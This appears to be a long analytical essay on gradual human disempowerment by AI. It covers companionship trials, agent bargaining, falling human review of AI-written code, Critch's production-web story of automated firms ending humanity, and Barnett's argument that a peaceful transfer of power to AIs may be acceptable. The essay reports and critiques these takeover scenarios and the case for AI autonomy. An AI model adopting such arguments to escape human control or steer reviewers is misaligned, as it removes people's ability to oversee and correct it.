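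A trial of AI companionship found a similar gap between what people like at first and what is good for them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier and more personal for some people and more distant for others. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the friendlier versions still felt sadder when conversations ended, increasingly so over the month. The four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

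*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. The trial doesn't show that AI companions are addictive. Kirk and colleagues also found that people preferred moderate friendliness to the most intense version, so people's tastes still put some limit on what kind of AI could be profitable.

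### Does harm to individuals add up?

Individuals can lose their judgement while humanity keeps its influence, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an electorate of one million is evenly split, and chatbots mislead 10,000 voters into changing sides. If half of them switch in each direction, the election is still tied, but if they all switch in the same direction, one side wins by 20,000 votes. The chatbots mislead the same number of people in both cases but change the result only in the second.

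The worst cases in *Who's in Charge?* are closer to the first pattern. Claude usually distorted people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, which pushes different people in different directions. This can still do collective damage, because citizens who each believe in a different conspiracy will find it hard to agree on what the government should do. But it doesn't give AIs or their owners control over public opinion. The biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured are much milder, but they may matter more for collective influence because many models share them.

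Humans could also lose collective influence without any harm to their individual judgement. If AIs gave every reader an accurate summary of the news, each reader might be better informed than she is today. But if AIs also decided which stories to investigate, people would have less influence over what their society argues about. Studies of single conversations could not detect this loss. Current evidence shows that AI can affect people's words, opinions and personal decisions, but not that humans are losing control of their culture.

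### What people choose

Optimists can reply that nobody has ever controlled culture. Medieval peasants had little say in what the Church taught them, and 20th-century viewers chose among a few television channels. Languages, religions and tastes changed anyway, often in ways earlier generations would have hated. People also choose AI products because they find them useful or enjoyable. A student with no tutor can now ask an AI questions at any hour in her own language, and someone who writes badly can use one to make herself understood. That may give many people more influence over culture than they used to have.

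The reply is strongest where people can judge the results for themselves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the AI about as helpful whether or not it was friendly, and the appeal of friendliness wore off within weeks. The reply is weaker where people can't easily spot mistakes, such as the false claims in the persuasion experiments.

People's choices about what to read and watch protect their influence over culture only while AIs make culture for humans. A publisher that sells to people has to please them, even if AI writes every book. Kulveit and colleagues think human creators may one day cater mainly to AI audiences, much as people who make videos now tailor their work to recommendation algorithms. If AIs did most of the reading and buying, a book that people loved could still fail, and the influence of human taste would depend on how much of the money humans still had.

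## Would it help if every AI faithfully served its user?

People can often avoid a danger they see coming, and AI might help them see this one. Suppose every AI did what its user wanted. A voter could ask hers whether a new law would leave her with less influence in twenty years, and have it find a million other people with the same worry. This is probably the most serious objection to the gradual disempowerment critique, because it accepts most of what Kulveit and his co-authors say about incentives and still expects people to stop the loss. It has five premises:

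1. AIs do what their users want, which includes warning them of dangers they would want to know about.
2. These AIs understand politics and economics at least as well as the people who warn of gradual disempowerment today.
3. Almost nobody wants humans to lose their influence.
4. With AI's help, people can cheaply agree on a remedy and hold one another to it.
5. When the warning comes, people still have the power to carry the remedy out.

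If all five are true, people should be able to stop a slow loss of influence that nobody wants. At least they wouldn't lose it through ignorance. The shareholders in Christiano's story, for example, would have honest advisers instead of ones who fooled them into thinking they had some effect on the world.

A simpler version doesn't need people to agree on anything. If each AI competes on its owner's behalf and hands over whatever it earns, the owners get the surplus even if they don't understand the business. They could lose only if something else went wrong, for example if the competition used up the whole surplus, as an arms race can, or did permanent damage before anyone collected it.

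### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes in detail how people might reach such agreements. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure that everyone pays. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and Krier thinks they are why societies fall back on blunt rules and bans.

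In one of his examples, a delivery truck plans a route down a street where a child has asthma. The family's AI agent knows this and asks a high price for letting diesel fumes past the house. The truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay the households on the street or take another route. Suppose using the street saves $6 and each of the 40 households wants at least 10 cents (these numbers are invented). The truck's agent can pay them $4 in total and still save $2. If the family with the asthmatic child wants $5 instead, the total rises to $8.90 and the agent chooses another route. Without agents, this bargaining wouldn't happen, because nobody would hire a lawyer over 10 cents.

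Easier bargaining could also give weak people more leverage. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price. To deter people from holding out for absurd sums, Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the least they would accept, and software would turn the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would get the same price if the deal went through, so he thinks exaggerating would gain them nothing and might kill the deal. An owner who tried to block a development by claiming her house was worth $10 million might also have to pay tax on that value.

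The same method could in principle slow gradual disempowerment. A company that wanted to dismiss its last human managers might have to buy the consent of everyone who would lose influence as a result. But those people could sell their consent only if the law gave them a right to that influence.

### Who holds the rights at the start

In the truck example, if the households want $4 in total, the truck will use the street whoever holds the right, but the right affects how well off each side ends up. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck's owner might pay them $5, leaving each side $1 better off than if the truck had gone round. If trucks have a right to the road, the owner pays nothing and keeps the $6, and the residents suffer $4 of harm.

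Krier makes this point himself and calls the initial division of rights a constitutional choice. He adds that the division can change what happens as well as who benefits, since people can only bid what they can afford. For example, a poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now.

Krier applied the idea to noise in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast. Before 11 pm, someone who wanted quiet would pay a neighbour not to make noise, and after 11 pm the neighbour would pay to make it. When a host asked about a colleague who never showered, Krier's instinct was that the man had a right to smell, so the others would have to pay him to wash. He called such choices about rights "deeply political" and would start with the rights people already have, then let democratic governments adjust them.

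Under today's law, companies are mostly free to automate. If bargaining started from that law, people who wanted a company to keep its human managers would have to pay it to do so, perhaps after losing their wages. Their best chance would be to change the law by voting.

The government might not keep its side of a bargain either. Courts can make a trucking company pay, but no higher authority can make the state keep its own promises. Krier acknowledges this problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has discussed in terms of a "political Coase theorem". Krier hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits of officials would deter abuse. They would make abuse easier to notice, but citizens would still need some way to punish it.

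#### Agreements among many people

Bargaining among more than two parties can also fail, even if talking costs nothing. Suppose any two of three landowners can earn 100 by combining their plots. Anna and Ben agree to split it equally. Carla offers Ben 60 to join her instead, and Anna, now with nothing, offers Carla 50. Someone can always propose a deal that two of them prefer. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes this as a challenge to broad readings of Coase's theory, though Coase said such examples had not changed his views. Faster agents might only cycle through these deals faster. A rule that made the first signed deal binding would stop the cycle, but somebody would have to impose it.

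Another problem is that everyone benefits from protecting human influence, whether or not they help pay for it. A campaign that costs $1 million and benefits a million people by $10 each is well worth funding. But if each extra dollar adds $10 of benefit, split among all of them, the person who gives it gets back a thousandth of a cent. Her loyal agent might advise her to let other people pay, unless it could sign a contract that bound everyone to contribute.

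Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goals that many people share but would rather not pay for alone. It concludes that the gains from cooperating on these goals are larger when more people hold power, as long as they can coordinate on a large scale. It suggests that taxation could provide this coordination. Taxes do solve the problem, but only if people can still direct their government.

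### Two firms that hand over their decisions

Loyal AIs could even make the problem worse by giving good advice to competitors. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to let human managers keep making the main decisions or delegate them to AI. If neither delegates, each firm earns its owners 10. A firm that delegates alone acts faster and takes 4 from its rival. But each group of owners loses 3 for every firm that delegates, because delegation weakens human influence, perhaps by getting officials used to dealing only with machines. Firm A's payoff comes first.

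| | B keeps human managers | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human managers** | 10 / 10 | 3 / 11 |
| **A delegates** | 11 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Whatever B does, A's owners are better off by 1 if A delegates, so a loyal AI should advise delegating. B's AI gives the same advice, and both groups of owners end up with 4 when they could have had 10. With more firms, the incentive to delegate grows, because each group of owners bears less of the harm it causes. If the same total harm of 6 were spread over a hundred groups, a firm that delegated could gain 4 and lose only 0.06.

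Loyal AIs would also see this trap and could propose a contract with a fine of 2 for delegating. Each firm would then do better by keeping its managers, whatever the other did, and both would earn 10. But the contract would be hard to enforce, because a manager who signs whatever the AI suggests looks much like one who makes the decision herself. The deal might also count as a cartel under competition law, and a third firm that refused to sign could take business from both.

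The table also assumes that AI only moves profits from one firm to the other. If delegating made each firm more productive and added 8 to its earnings, both would end up with 12, and their owners would be right to delegate. The trap exists only if delegation adds less than 6, the amount each group of owners loses when both firms delegate. Someone who cares little about influence would put that loss close to zero and see no trap.

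### The production web

Andrew Critch's "production web", which Kulveit and his co-authors quote, is the most detailed example of competing firms serving human needs less and less. The scenario, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), begins with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another and with robotic factories. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous payouts. Everyone can buy many goods very cheaply.

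Meanwhile, human-run banks have become too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Suing is hard because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

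Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax theirs or fall behind. Humans die out in every version. Critch attributes this to the competitive pressure to produce, which acts on everyone regardless of which company or machine takes each step. He therefore doubts that fixing any single AI or firm would be enough. Since he wrote all the endings, their agreement isn't evidence that the real world would end the same way. The stories do show that a remedy aimed at one step could fail because another company might take that step instead.

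They are a weaker reply to the objection about faithful AIs. The companies' real aims are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, so these AIs don't seem to serve anyone faithfully. A company that did serve its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly, and pay them the profits. But it would seem to have no reason to use up the oxygen, since its shareholders need to breathe.

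The best answer is probably that loyal AIs could still ruin something their owners share, unless the owners agreed on limits. In the payoff table, each company's shareholders receive all the profit from its furnaces but suffer only a small part of the damage. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against sidelining humans and reducing the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

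Governments have had good warning of problems like this before. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. They have done much worse with carbon dioxide, despite decades of warnings from scientists, because so much of the economy runs on fossil fuels. An economy that relied on AI managers might be at least as hard to change. Better warnings would help, but these cases suggest that the difficulty of acting on them matters more.

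### Faithful to whom?

Many AIs will serve organisations rather than people. For example, a pension fund might tell its AI to maximise returns, and the AI, faithfully serving the fund as its user, might pay for lobbying that most of the pensioners would oppose. This gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' view that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

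Even an AI that serves a single person has to decide which of her wishes to follow. Krier told the podcast that an agent could just carry out its user's instructions, or it could serve a larger goal of hers, such as being liked at work, by hinting that it was time to shower. He admitted that such nudging is controversial. An agent that just carries out instructions might never mention gradual disempowerment to someone who only asked it to book her holidays. One that serves her larger goals might mention it, but she would be trusting it to know what she really wanted.

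To help people who can't afford an agent, Krier suggests that governments could provide agent vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, or give everyone a basic allowance of computing power. Cheap agents might still get worse deals than expensive ones. He recalled on Justified Posteriors that Anthropic had let employees use agents to trade things they owned. Everyone was happy with the results, but people with more capable models gained more, and the others didn't notice what they had missed. He expects this advantage to shrink eventually, noting that Elon Musk has the same phone as everyone else.

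A voucher for an AI agent gives someone a good negotiator but doesn't increase the amount she can offer. Suppose a tenant has $500 a month to spend and a data centre would pay $1,000 for the plot where she lives. Even if her agent takes into account that her home matters to her more than anything, it can't offer more than $500. If a few people own most of the AI companies, their loyal AIs will outbid everyone else's in most of these cases.

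Krier would therefore settle some questions by a vote in which rich and poor count equally, and use prices for matters such as delivery routes. That would protect the tenant if her neighbourhood's future went to a vote and the winners of the auction had to accept the result.

It may also be wrong to assume that almost nobody wants humans in general to lose influence. Both groups of owners in the payoff table suffered equally, but someone who owned much of the AI industry might gain far more from automation than she lost, and a faithful AI would help her secure that gain. Others could offer to pay her to hold back, but she would ask for more than most of them could afford.

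### Can people keep checking?

People also need some way to know that their AIs are faithful. An owner who can't follow what her AI does has to trust that it is loyal. Software companies offer early evidence about this, because they use AI heavily and keep records of who checked what. Developers usually submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague can read before it is merged into the main code.

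*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, output had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

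Human review declined. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the new ones tended to be larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

The usual measures of quality didn't get worse, though. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and fixes made after merging stayed flat. Perhaps automated review works well and people were right to rely on it. But a company can only undo mistakes that somebody notices, so these figures are less reassuring about subtle faults. They also come from a company that encouraged AI use and set no limits on it, and He and colleagues warn that its gains are probably higher than average.

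Public code from AI developers shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal review from a second person. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code as AI use grew.

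However, people may still pay close attention to AI's work in some settings, especially where it is new to them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. All five agents' pull requests were merged faster than humans' were, possibly because their changes were smaller and simpler.

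Most reviewers now use AI to help them check code. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to choose which changes deserved their attention. The study found no sign that this had solved the problem of volume. A faithful AI probably helps reviewers make good use of their scarce time, but an unfaithful one may steer them away from the changes they most need to read.

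People needn't check everything, however. If one decision in a hundred is faulty, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether the AI makes ten thousand decisions or ten billion. If only one in 100,000 is faulty, the chance falls to 0.3%. People could therefore use random audits to learn whether their AIs were generally serving them, provided the auditors could recognise a fault. But the audits would be unlikely to catch a rare decision that gave away something important.

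### A narrower objection

The objection is strongest as a claim about the next several years. As long as people can still vote, strike and enforce their rights in court, faithful AIs could help them understand what they stand to lose and organise to protect it. Humans would then be much less likely to lose their influence simply because nobody noticed, or because those who did couldn't find one another. Kulveit and his co-authors would need to point to more than individual incentives to show that humans would lose influence anyway.

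But people would need agreements that bind competitors, including those abroad, and a state willing to enforce them. Everyone would also need something to bargain with besides an agent, such as a vote that counts, a legal right or a share of the companies.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Krier expects governments to adopt AI agents more slowly than businesses do, and notes that parts of the British and German governments still use fax machines. He adds that Estonia has automated much of its government very well, but that this didn't give its neighbours a strong incentive to copy it quickly. Companies might therefore hand most of their decisions to AI years before citizens could use their own agents to bargain over whether companies should do so.

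## Is a peaceful loss of human control bad?

People need to protect their influence only if losing it would be bad. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AIs to end up with much of the power, but they doubt that a peaceful transfer would be a disaster. Their position combines value judgements with predictions about how AIs would behave, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### What Barnett accepts and what he rules out

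In his January 2025 essay on AI autonomy, Barnett distinguished peaceful human disempowerment from the violent kind. In the peaceful kind, humans lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making without a war over it, and humans and AIs keep cooperating. It would not count as peaceful if AIs later turned on humans, heated the atmosphere until people could not survive, stole all human wealth and left people dramatically poorer, or subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights.

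These limits exclude the worst outcomes but leave many others open. Suppose a legislature lawfully ended human voting but left people their property and access to the courts. Humans would not have lost all their rights. Barnett wrote that humans and AIs would share power, so he would probably object, but he didn't specify how much power humans would have to keep.

Barnett defends this outcome by arguing that whether someone deserves legal freedom should depend on what kind of mind they have, not on the material it runs on. Children gain adult freedoms as they grow up, and we let them use those freedoms to become powerful. He sees no moral reason to refuse the same to a sufficiently sophisticated AI. He would extend freedoms to AIs gradually, because we know much less about how they will behave than about how children will.

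He also imagines parents who genetically engineer a daughter to serve them. The law protects her from abuse, but if she develops a harmless wish of her own, such as collecting paperclips, her parents may replace her or rewrite her preferences. Most people would be horrified by this, and Barnett thinks many alignment researchers propose much the same treatment for AIs.

This is a good argument against mistreating AIs with minds like ours, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create them. Few people think that couples who decide not to have children wrong the children they could have had. The speed of the change also matters, because people who are happy to leave the world to their children may still object to losing control of it while they are alive. In a town of 1,000 adults where 20 young people come of age each year, it takes 50 years for the newcomers to number 1,000, and by then most of the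 original adults have died. A company could start 1,000 copies of an AI in an afternoon.

Barnett has also compared AIs to immigrants. Immigration reduces the natives' share of votes and income, but both groups can gain from trade, which makes it very different from a foreign invasion. His opponent in that discussion wouldn't have called immigration disempowerment. The opponent mainly feared that AIs would seize power illegally, and said most of his concerns would disappear if AIs were certain never to break laws or lie. Gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AIs.

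The comparison between AIs and immigrants is partly persuasive, because many people think it would be wrong to keep foreigners out merely to preserve natives' share of influence. But governments decide how many immigrants to admit and when they may vote, and natives can vote to change those rules. Companies will decide how many AIs there are unless governments limit the number.

### What happened to the aristocrats

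Barnett's third comparison comes from *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, where Beren uses the European aristocracy to show that owners can lose control. Barnett drew a more cheerful lesson. Landowners lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Some profited by investing in industry, and many of the others continued to live well. In a comment on the essay, he added that aristocrats might have delayed industrialisation by several decades, but that many of them gained from it individually. He called his view "extremely unpopular" but expected it to become less so.

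One reader called this "advance capitulation" and asked whether he could have all Barnett's things. If people change their values to favour whoever wins, any takeover becomes desirable by definition. The joke is a little unfair, since Barnett includes AIs in his moral circle because of the kind of minds they might have, and he would not excuse a violent winner. But the reader also asked whether AIs would include humans in theirs, which Barnett's principle can't guarantee.

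Beren agrees with Barnett about living standards. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

However, aristocrats may have kept their comforts partly because other people still needed to keep the peace with them. In 1903 the British government lent Irish tenants the money to buy their farms and paid a 12% bonus to landlords who sold. The landlords had many allies in the House of Lords, which could still block most bills. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took the Russian nobility's estates without paying for them, since the nobles no longer had an army or a parliament to give them bargaining power.

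Bargaining power can't be the whole explanation. British nobles did not lose everything after the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. Taxes on the largest inheritances reached 80% by 1949 and many families sold their estates, but the law still protected their savings as it did a shopkeeper's. Assadi hopes for similar protection for humans, and an earlier section examined how secure it would be.

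Even the unlucky aristocrats could take jobs or marry into industrial families, and the people who replaced them also needed food and clean air. Humans who can't sell their labour would have fewer ways to adapt. Barnett suggests some might upload their minds to computers and upgrade them, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

### Is it only fear of change?

In the interview described earlier, Besiroglu told Patel that a peaceful process was much less worrying, and Erdil asked whether biological humans should expect to make all the important decisions forever. Erdil said that even without AI, he would be surprised if humans still made all those decisions in a million years, or still had a culture we would recognise. He credited the economist Robin Hanson with the point that much of the fear of AI is really fear of change, especially fast change. Besiroglu added that faster change among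 humans would also destroy things people care about. For example, people who save more and take more risks would gain influence, and their values would spread.

Patel replied that AI would bring "a very different vector of change", meaning that the direction of change would differ as well as the speed. Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for this. Patel then offered an argument, but it was mostly about speed. He suggested that if norms change slowly, more of the people alive at the time have some influence on the result. Erdil accepted that one person's odd preferences could matter a great deal if a single company's AI suddenly pulled ahead of everyone else's, but he expected automation to spread much more widely.

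The work of Kulveit and colleagues contains a better argument for a difference in direction. However much human values have changed, they have always had to keep enough people alive to hold them, while values that spread among AIs would not have to keep people alive, as the section on culture explained. Erdil can reply that AIs trained on human writing will inherit many human values, but the history of human change can't establish that prediction about AI.

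Hanson does worry about some kinds of change. Kulveit and his co-authors cite his warning that cultures may drift in catastrophically harmful ways as they lose the feedback that used to favour customs good for people.

Erdil's view of history raises another difficulty for the optimists. Patel cited the British campaign against slavery as evidence that people can deliberately improve the future. Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrialisation had made it inefficient, and pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. He thinks a society's values depend far more on its technology and economy than on what individuals did centuries before. If he is right, the values of an automated economy will be those that work well in it, and these might not include kindness towards humans who contribute nothing.

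### Which disagreements are moral?

Kulveit and his co-authors judge the same future very differently. They describe AIs devoting nearly all of a fast-growing economy to computing infrastructure and to calculations that serve no human purpose and that no human understands. They consider this an enormous loss even if people stay comfortable, and cite Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. On this view, the loss includes everything people might have chosen to achieve, such as restoring the rainforests or settling other planets, which they could not do with only a tiny share of resources.

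The paper's claim about culture is more cautious. If AIs made most art and media but still made them for humans, that would be "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would find it harder to correct harmful trends.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Optimists | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a smaller human share of power bad if people live well? | Moral | Barnett: not necessarily | Yes, an enormous loss |
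| Should AIs' own goals count? | Moral | Barnett: yes, if they have the right kind of mind | They measure success by what humans want |
| Will AIs have such minds? | Prediction and philosophy | Barnett: probably | They leave this open |
| Will humans stay comfortable? | Prediction | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Will the new order last? | Prediction | Erdil doubts that any values would last for millions of years | Humans may be unable to recover |

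The second row shows why the two sides often fail to answer each other's arguments. Kulveit and his co-authors define an aligned system as one that satisfies what humans want, and they set aside whether today's systems are just. If AIs used the economy for things that mattered greatly to them, this would count only as a loss by the paper's measure. The paper therefore doesn't answer Barnett's claim that AIs' interests should count as well.

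People also differ in how much they value self-government. In 1958 Guinea voted by a huge majority for immediate independence, even though France had threatened to withdraw its support. The French then left, taking equipment with them. In 1976 the island of Mayotte voted almost unanimously to stay French. Some people will give up a good deal of money for control over their own affairs, so Barnett can't assume that prosperity would compensate everyone.

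### What if AIs have no inner life?

Barnett gives two reasons to expect advanced AIs to be conscious. First, consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests that it is useful and might arise in machines that behave similarly. Second, acting intelligently in the world requires perception and long-term planning, which he thinks may be enough for many morally important kinds of consciousness. Both reasons depend on functionalism, the view that what a mind does determines whether it is conscious, so someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body can reject them.

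He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which values the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, an AI might matter even if it could not feel pleasure or pain as we do. But if only experience matters and AIs have none, almost everything the AI economy produced beyond what humans received would be worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar future, where growth continues after consciousness has disappeared, a "Disneyland with no children".

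Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future run by AIs is worth 100 if their lives matter and 1 if only the comfortable humans matter, while a slower future run by humans is worth 50. Handing over control then has the higher expected value only if the chance that AI lives matter is at least about 50%. Waiting to find out whether they matter may be better still. If the chance was exactly 50% and waiting lost a tenth of the value, people who waited and then chose the better future could expect 67.5, compared with 50.5 for handing over immediately.

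This assumes that the question can be answered and that humans would act on the answer. Barnett might reasonably doubt that they would, since slaveholders kept people enslaved despite plenty of evidence that those people had minds. There would also be other choices, such as a human-run future that included some AIs with good lives.

Concern for AIs is not automatically a reason to give up human control, because even if AIs matter morally, they may not create a good future for one another. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that he most wanted to avoid trillions of digital beings being tortured or forced to work, and he worried that suffering minds might turn out to be more efficient workers. Barnett expects AIs to have rich and varied goals, but varied goals can include cruel ones, and kind AIs could lose out to more ruthless competitors.

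### Would consent make it acceptable?

If people knowingly chose to hand power to AIs, it would be harder to say that anyone had wronged them. But small choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies handing over control through a series of sensible decisions that each save time or money, until nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Similarly, suppose voters approve 50 reforms, and each takes away 5% of the influence humans have left. Humans would end up with only about 8% of the influence they started with, even if voters would have rejected a single reform that took away the other 92%.

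Consent also requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues that deferring to an AI doesn't by itself disempower an individual, but can do so if it leads her to misunderstand the world or make judgements that aren't really her own. A public that learned about the reforms only from AIs with an interest in the result might not be able to give meaningful consent.

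Some people would gladly consent to a loss of human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses "AI successionists", who accept that AIs will succeed humanity, and describes a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worshipped an AI god. Some successionists explicitly oppose harming people. But they can't consent for other people, and nobody can consent for people who haven't been born. Earlier generations also made lasting choices for their descendants, such as building an industrial economy, but those descendants kept the power to regulate it.

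In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) thinks losing autonomy would be terrible even if AI served humanity's best interests. He expects people to hand over decisions until choosing for themselves only makes their lives worse. AI would then resemble the guardian a court appoints for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He believes no reward could compensate for losing autonomy, and recalls that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

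The example gives good reason to distrust powerful people's accounts of how contented their dependants are. It is weaker support for the claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy, because the slaves also suffered violence, which Krook's benevolent AI would not use. Krook is also writing mainly about control over one's own life. In Barnett's peaceful scenario, people might still choose their partners, their beliefs and how to spend their days, even though humans had little say in where civilisation was going.

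Krook's principle could even support Barnett. If contentment doesn't justify keeping a human in servitude, it probably doesn't justify building an AI to enjoy serving us either, assuming the AI has the kind of mind that deserves freedom.

People accept large restrictions on their freedom when they can later escape them. A court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008, and a judge ended it in 2021. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it, so a long period of dependence isn't enough. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that freedom does not include selling oneself into slavery, because the seller gives up every later choice. The same reasoning counts against a permanent transfer of power, even if everyone alive voted for it.

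Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that anyone can permanently set the course of the future. They expect values to keep drifting, and Besiroglu noted that digital information often disappears quickly, as dead links show. This is mainly an argument against one set of values lasting forever. Even if AIs changed their values every decade, they might never return any power to humans.

Slowing automation to keep humans in control would also do real harm. Erdil told Patel that each year of delay might mean that 100 million or more people now alive would die before AI could save them. That is probably too high, since only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but even a small fraction of that many deaths would be terrible. A dying patient might reasonably prefer a cure to a share in humanity's future influence. Giving up that influence for a cure is harder to justify if people could have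 had the cure a little later and kept their influence too.

### Can comfort outlast control?

Barnett's definition of a peaceful loss of control excludes mass impoverishment. If the process he defends left humans desperately poor, it would no longer count as peaceful, so it would not be a counterexample to his moral claim. But whether he is right to welcome the start of that process depends partly on how it is likely to end.

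Beren expects humans to live much better during a transition that could last decades or centuries. He thinks they will keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power, and that welfare states will share some of the new wealth with them. He thinks humans' long-run survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and whether they want the same resources as people. He also warns that people might pass the practical point of no return while they still legally own most of the economy, because AI managers would already be making its decisions.

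Competition for land, discussed earlier, could end this comfort. Kulveit and his co-authors add that businesses might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need if serving AIs were more profitable. Entertainment could stay almost free throughout, so people might still have good films to watch while the water system decayed.

None of this has to happen, but a small risk becomes a large one over a long enough period. If there were a 2% chance each decade that relative disempowerment became absolute, the chance of it happening within 300 years would be about 45%. Humans in control could also ruin themselves, for example in a nuclear war, so anyone comparing the two futures has to count both dangers. But people who still have influence can respond when they see trouble coming.

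Erdil gave similar advice. He told Patel that detailed plans for the distant future are mostly useless, and that it is better to stay flexible and build the capacity to intervene if something starts to go wrong. Humans would lose that capacity in an irreversible disempowerment, even a peaceful one. So even someone who shares Barnett's morality and doesn't mind AIs holding most of the wealth has a reason to want humans to keep some power, such as a veto over the use of farmland and water. Such a veto would protect humans only if AIs had reason to respect it.

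## Do the optimistic forecasts count this outcome?

A forecaster may report a low risk of disaster because she expects humans to keep control, or because she doesn't count losing control as a disaster. The number alone doesn't show which reason applies. To find out, we have to ask whether each forecaster would count it as a disaster if AIs obeyed every law and the economy boomed, but humans gradually lost power.

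### A model in which people receive everything

The most detailed of these forecasts is *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, where the Mechanize founders used to work. Users choose the assumptions and the model calculates what follows. It has three linked parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. The second turns effective compute into automation, so that AI can do a larger fraction of all tasks and put more "digital workers" on each. The third calculates what the economy produces:

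Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology (which the model holds fixed), K is physical capital, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. T combines all the labour tasks that people and AIs perform. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which lead to more automation.

Epoch's researchers assume that enough computing power eventually automates every task. So the model ends in the situation that worries Kulveit and his co-authors, where nobody needs human labour. What happens to people then depends on who gets the output, and *GATE* settles this with a simple rule:

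L × c + investment ≤ Y

L is the number of people and c is what each of them consumes. A "benevolent social planner" makes all the decisions and tries to give a representative household as much well-being from consumption as possible over time. People therefore consume all output except what the planner invests so that they can consume more later. Under this rule AIs consume nothing, so the human share of consumption is 100% at every date.

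This makes relative disempowerment impossible in the model. The planner would never build computing infrastructure for non-human purposes, which Kulveit and his co-authors fear, because it would add nothing to human consumption. Absolute disempowerment through competition for land is also impossible, because AIs in the model can't outbid people for land, though a shortage of it can slow growth.

The single household also hides inequality among humans. If one person consumes 1.9 and another 0.1, average consumption in the model is 1, the same as if both consumed 1. The model has no separate owners of capital, so it gives the same result whether everyone owns a share of the data centres or a few families own them all.

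Politics appears in the model only as settings the user chooses, such as a cap on the size of AI training runs, a tax on hardware or a subsidy for research. The model has no voters and no government that might stop serving them. In discussing its limitations, Epoch's researchers acknowledge that it leaves out wages, prices, interest rates and competition between AI companies, but they don't mention the assumption that people receive all the output.

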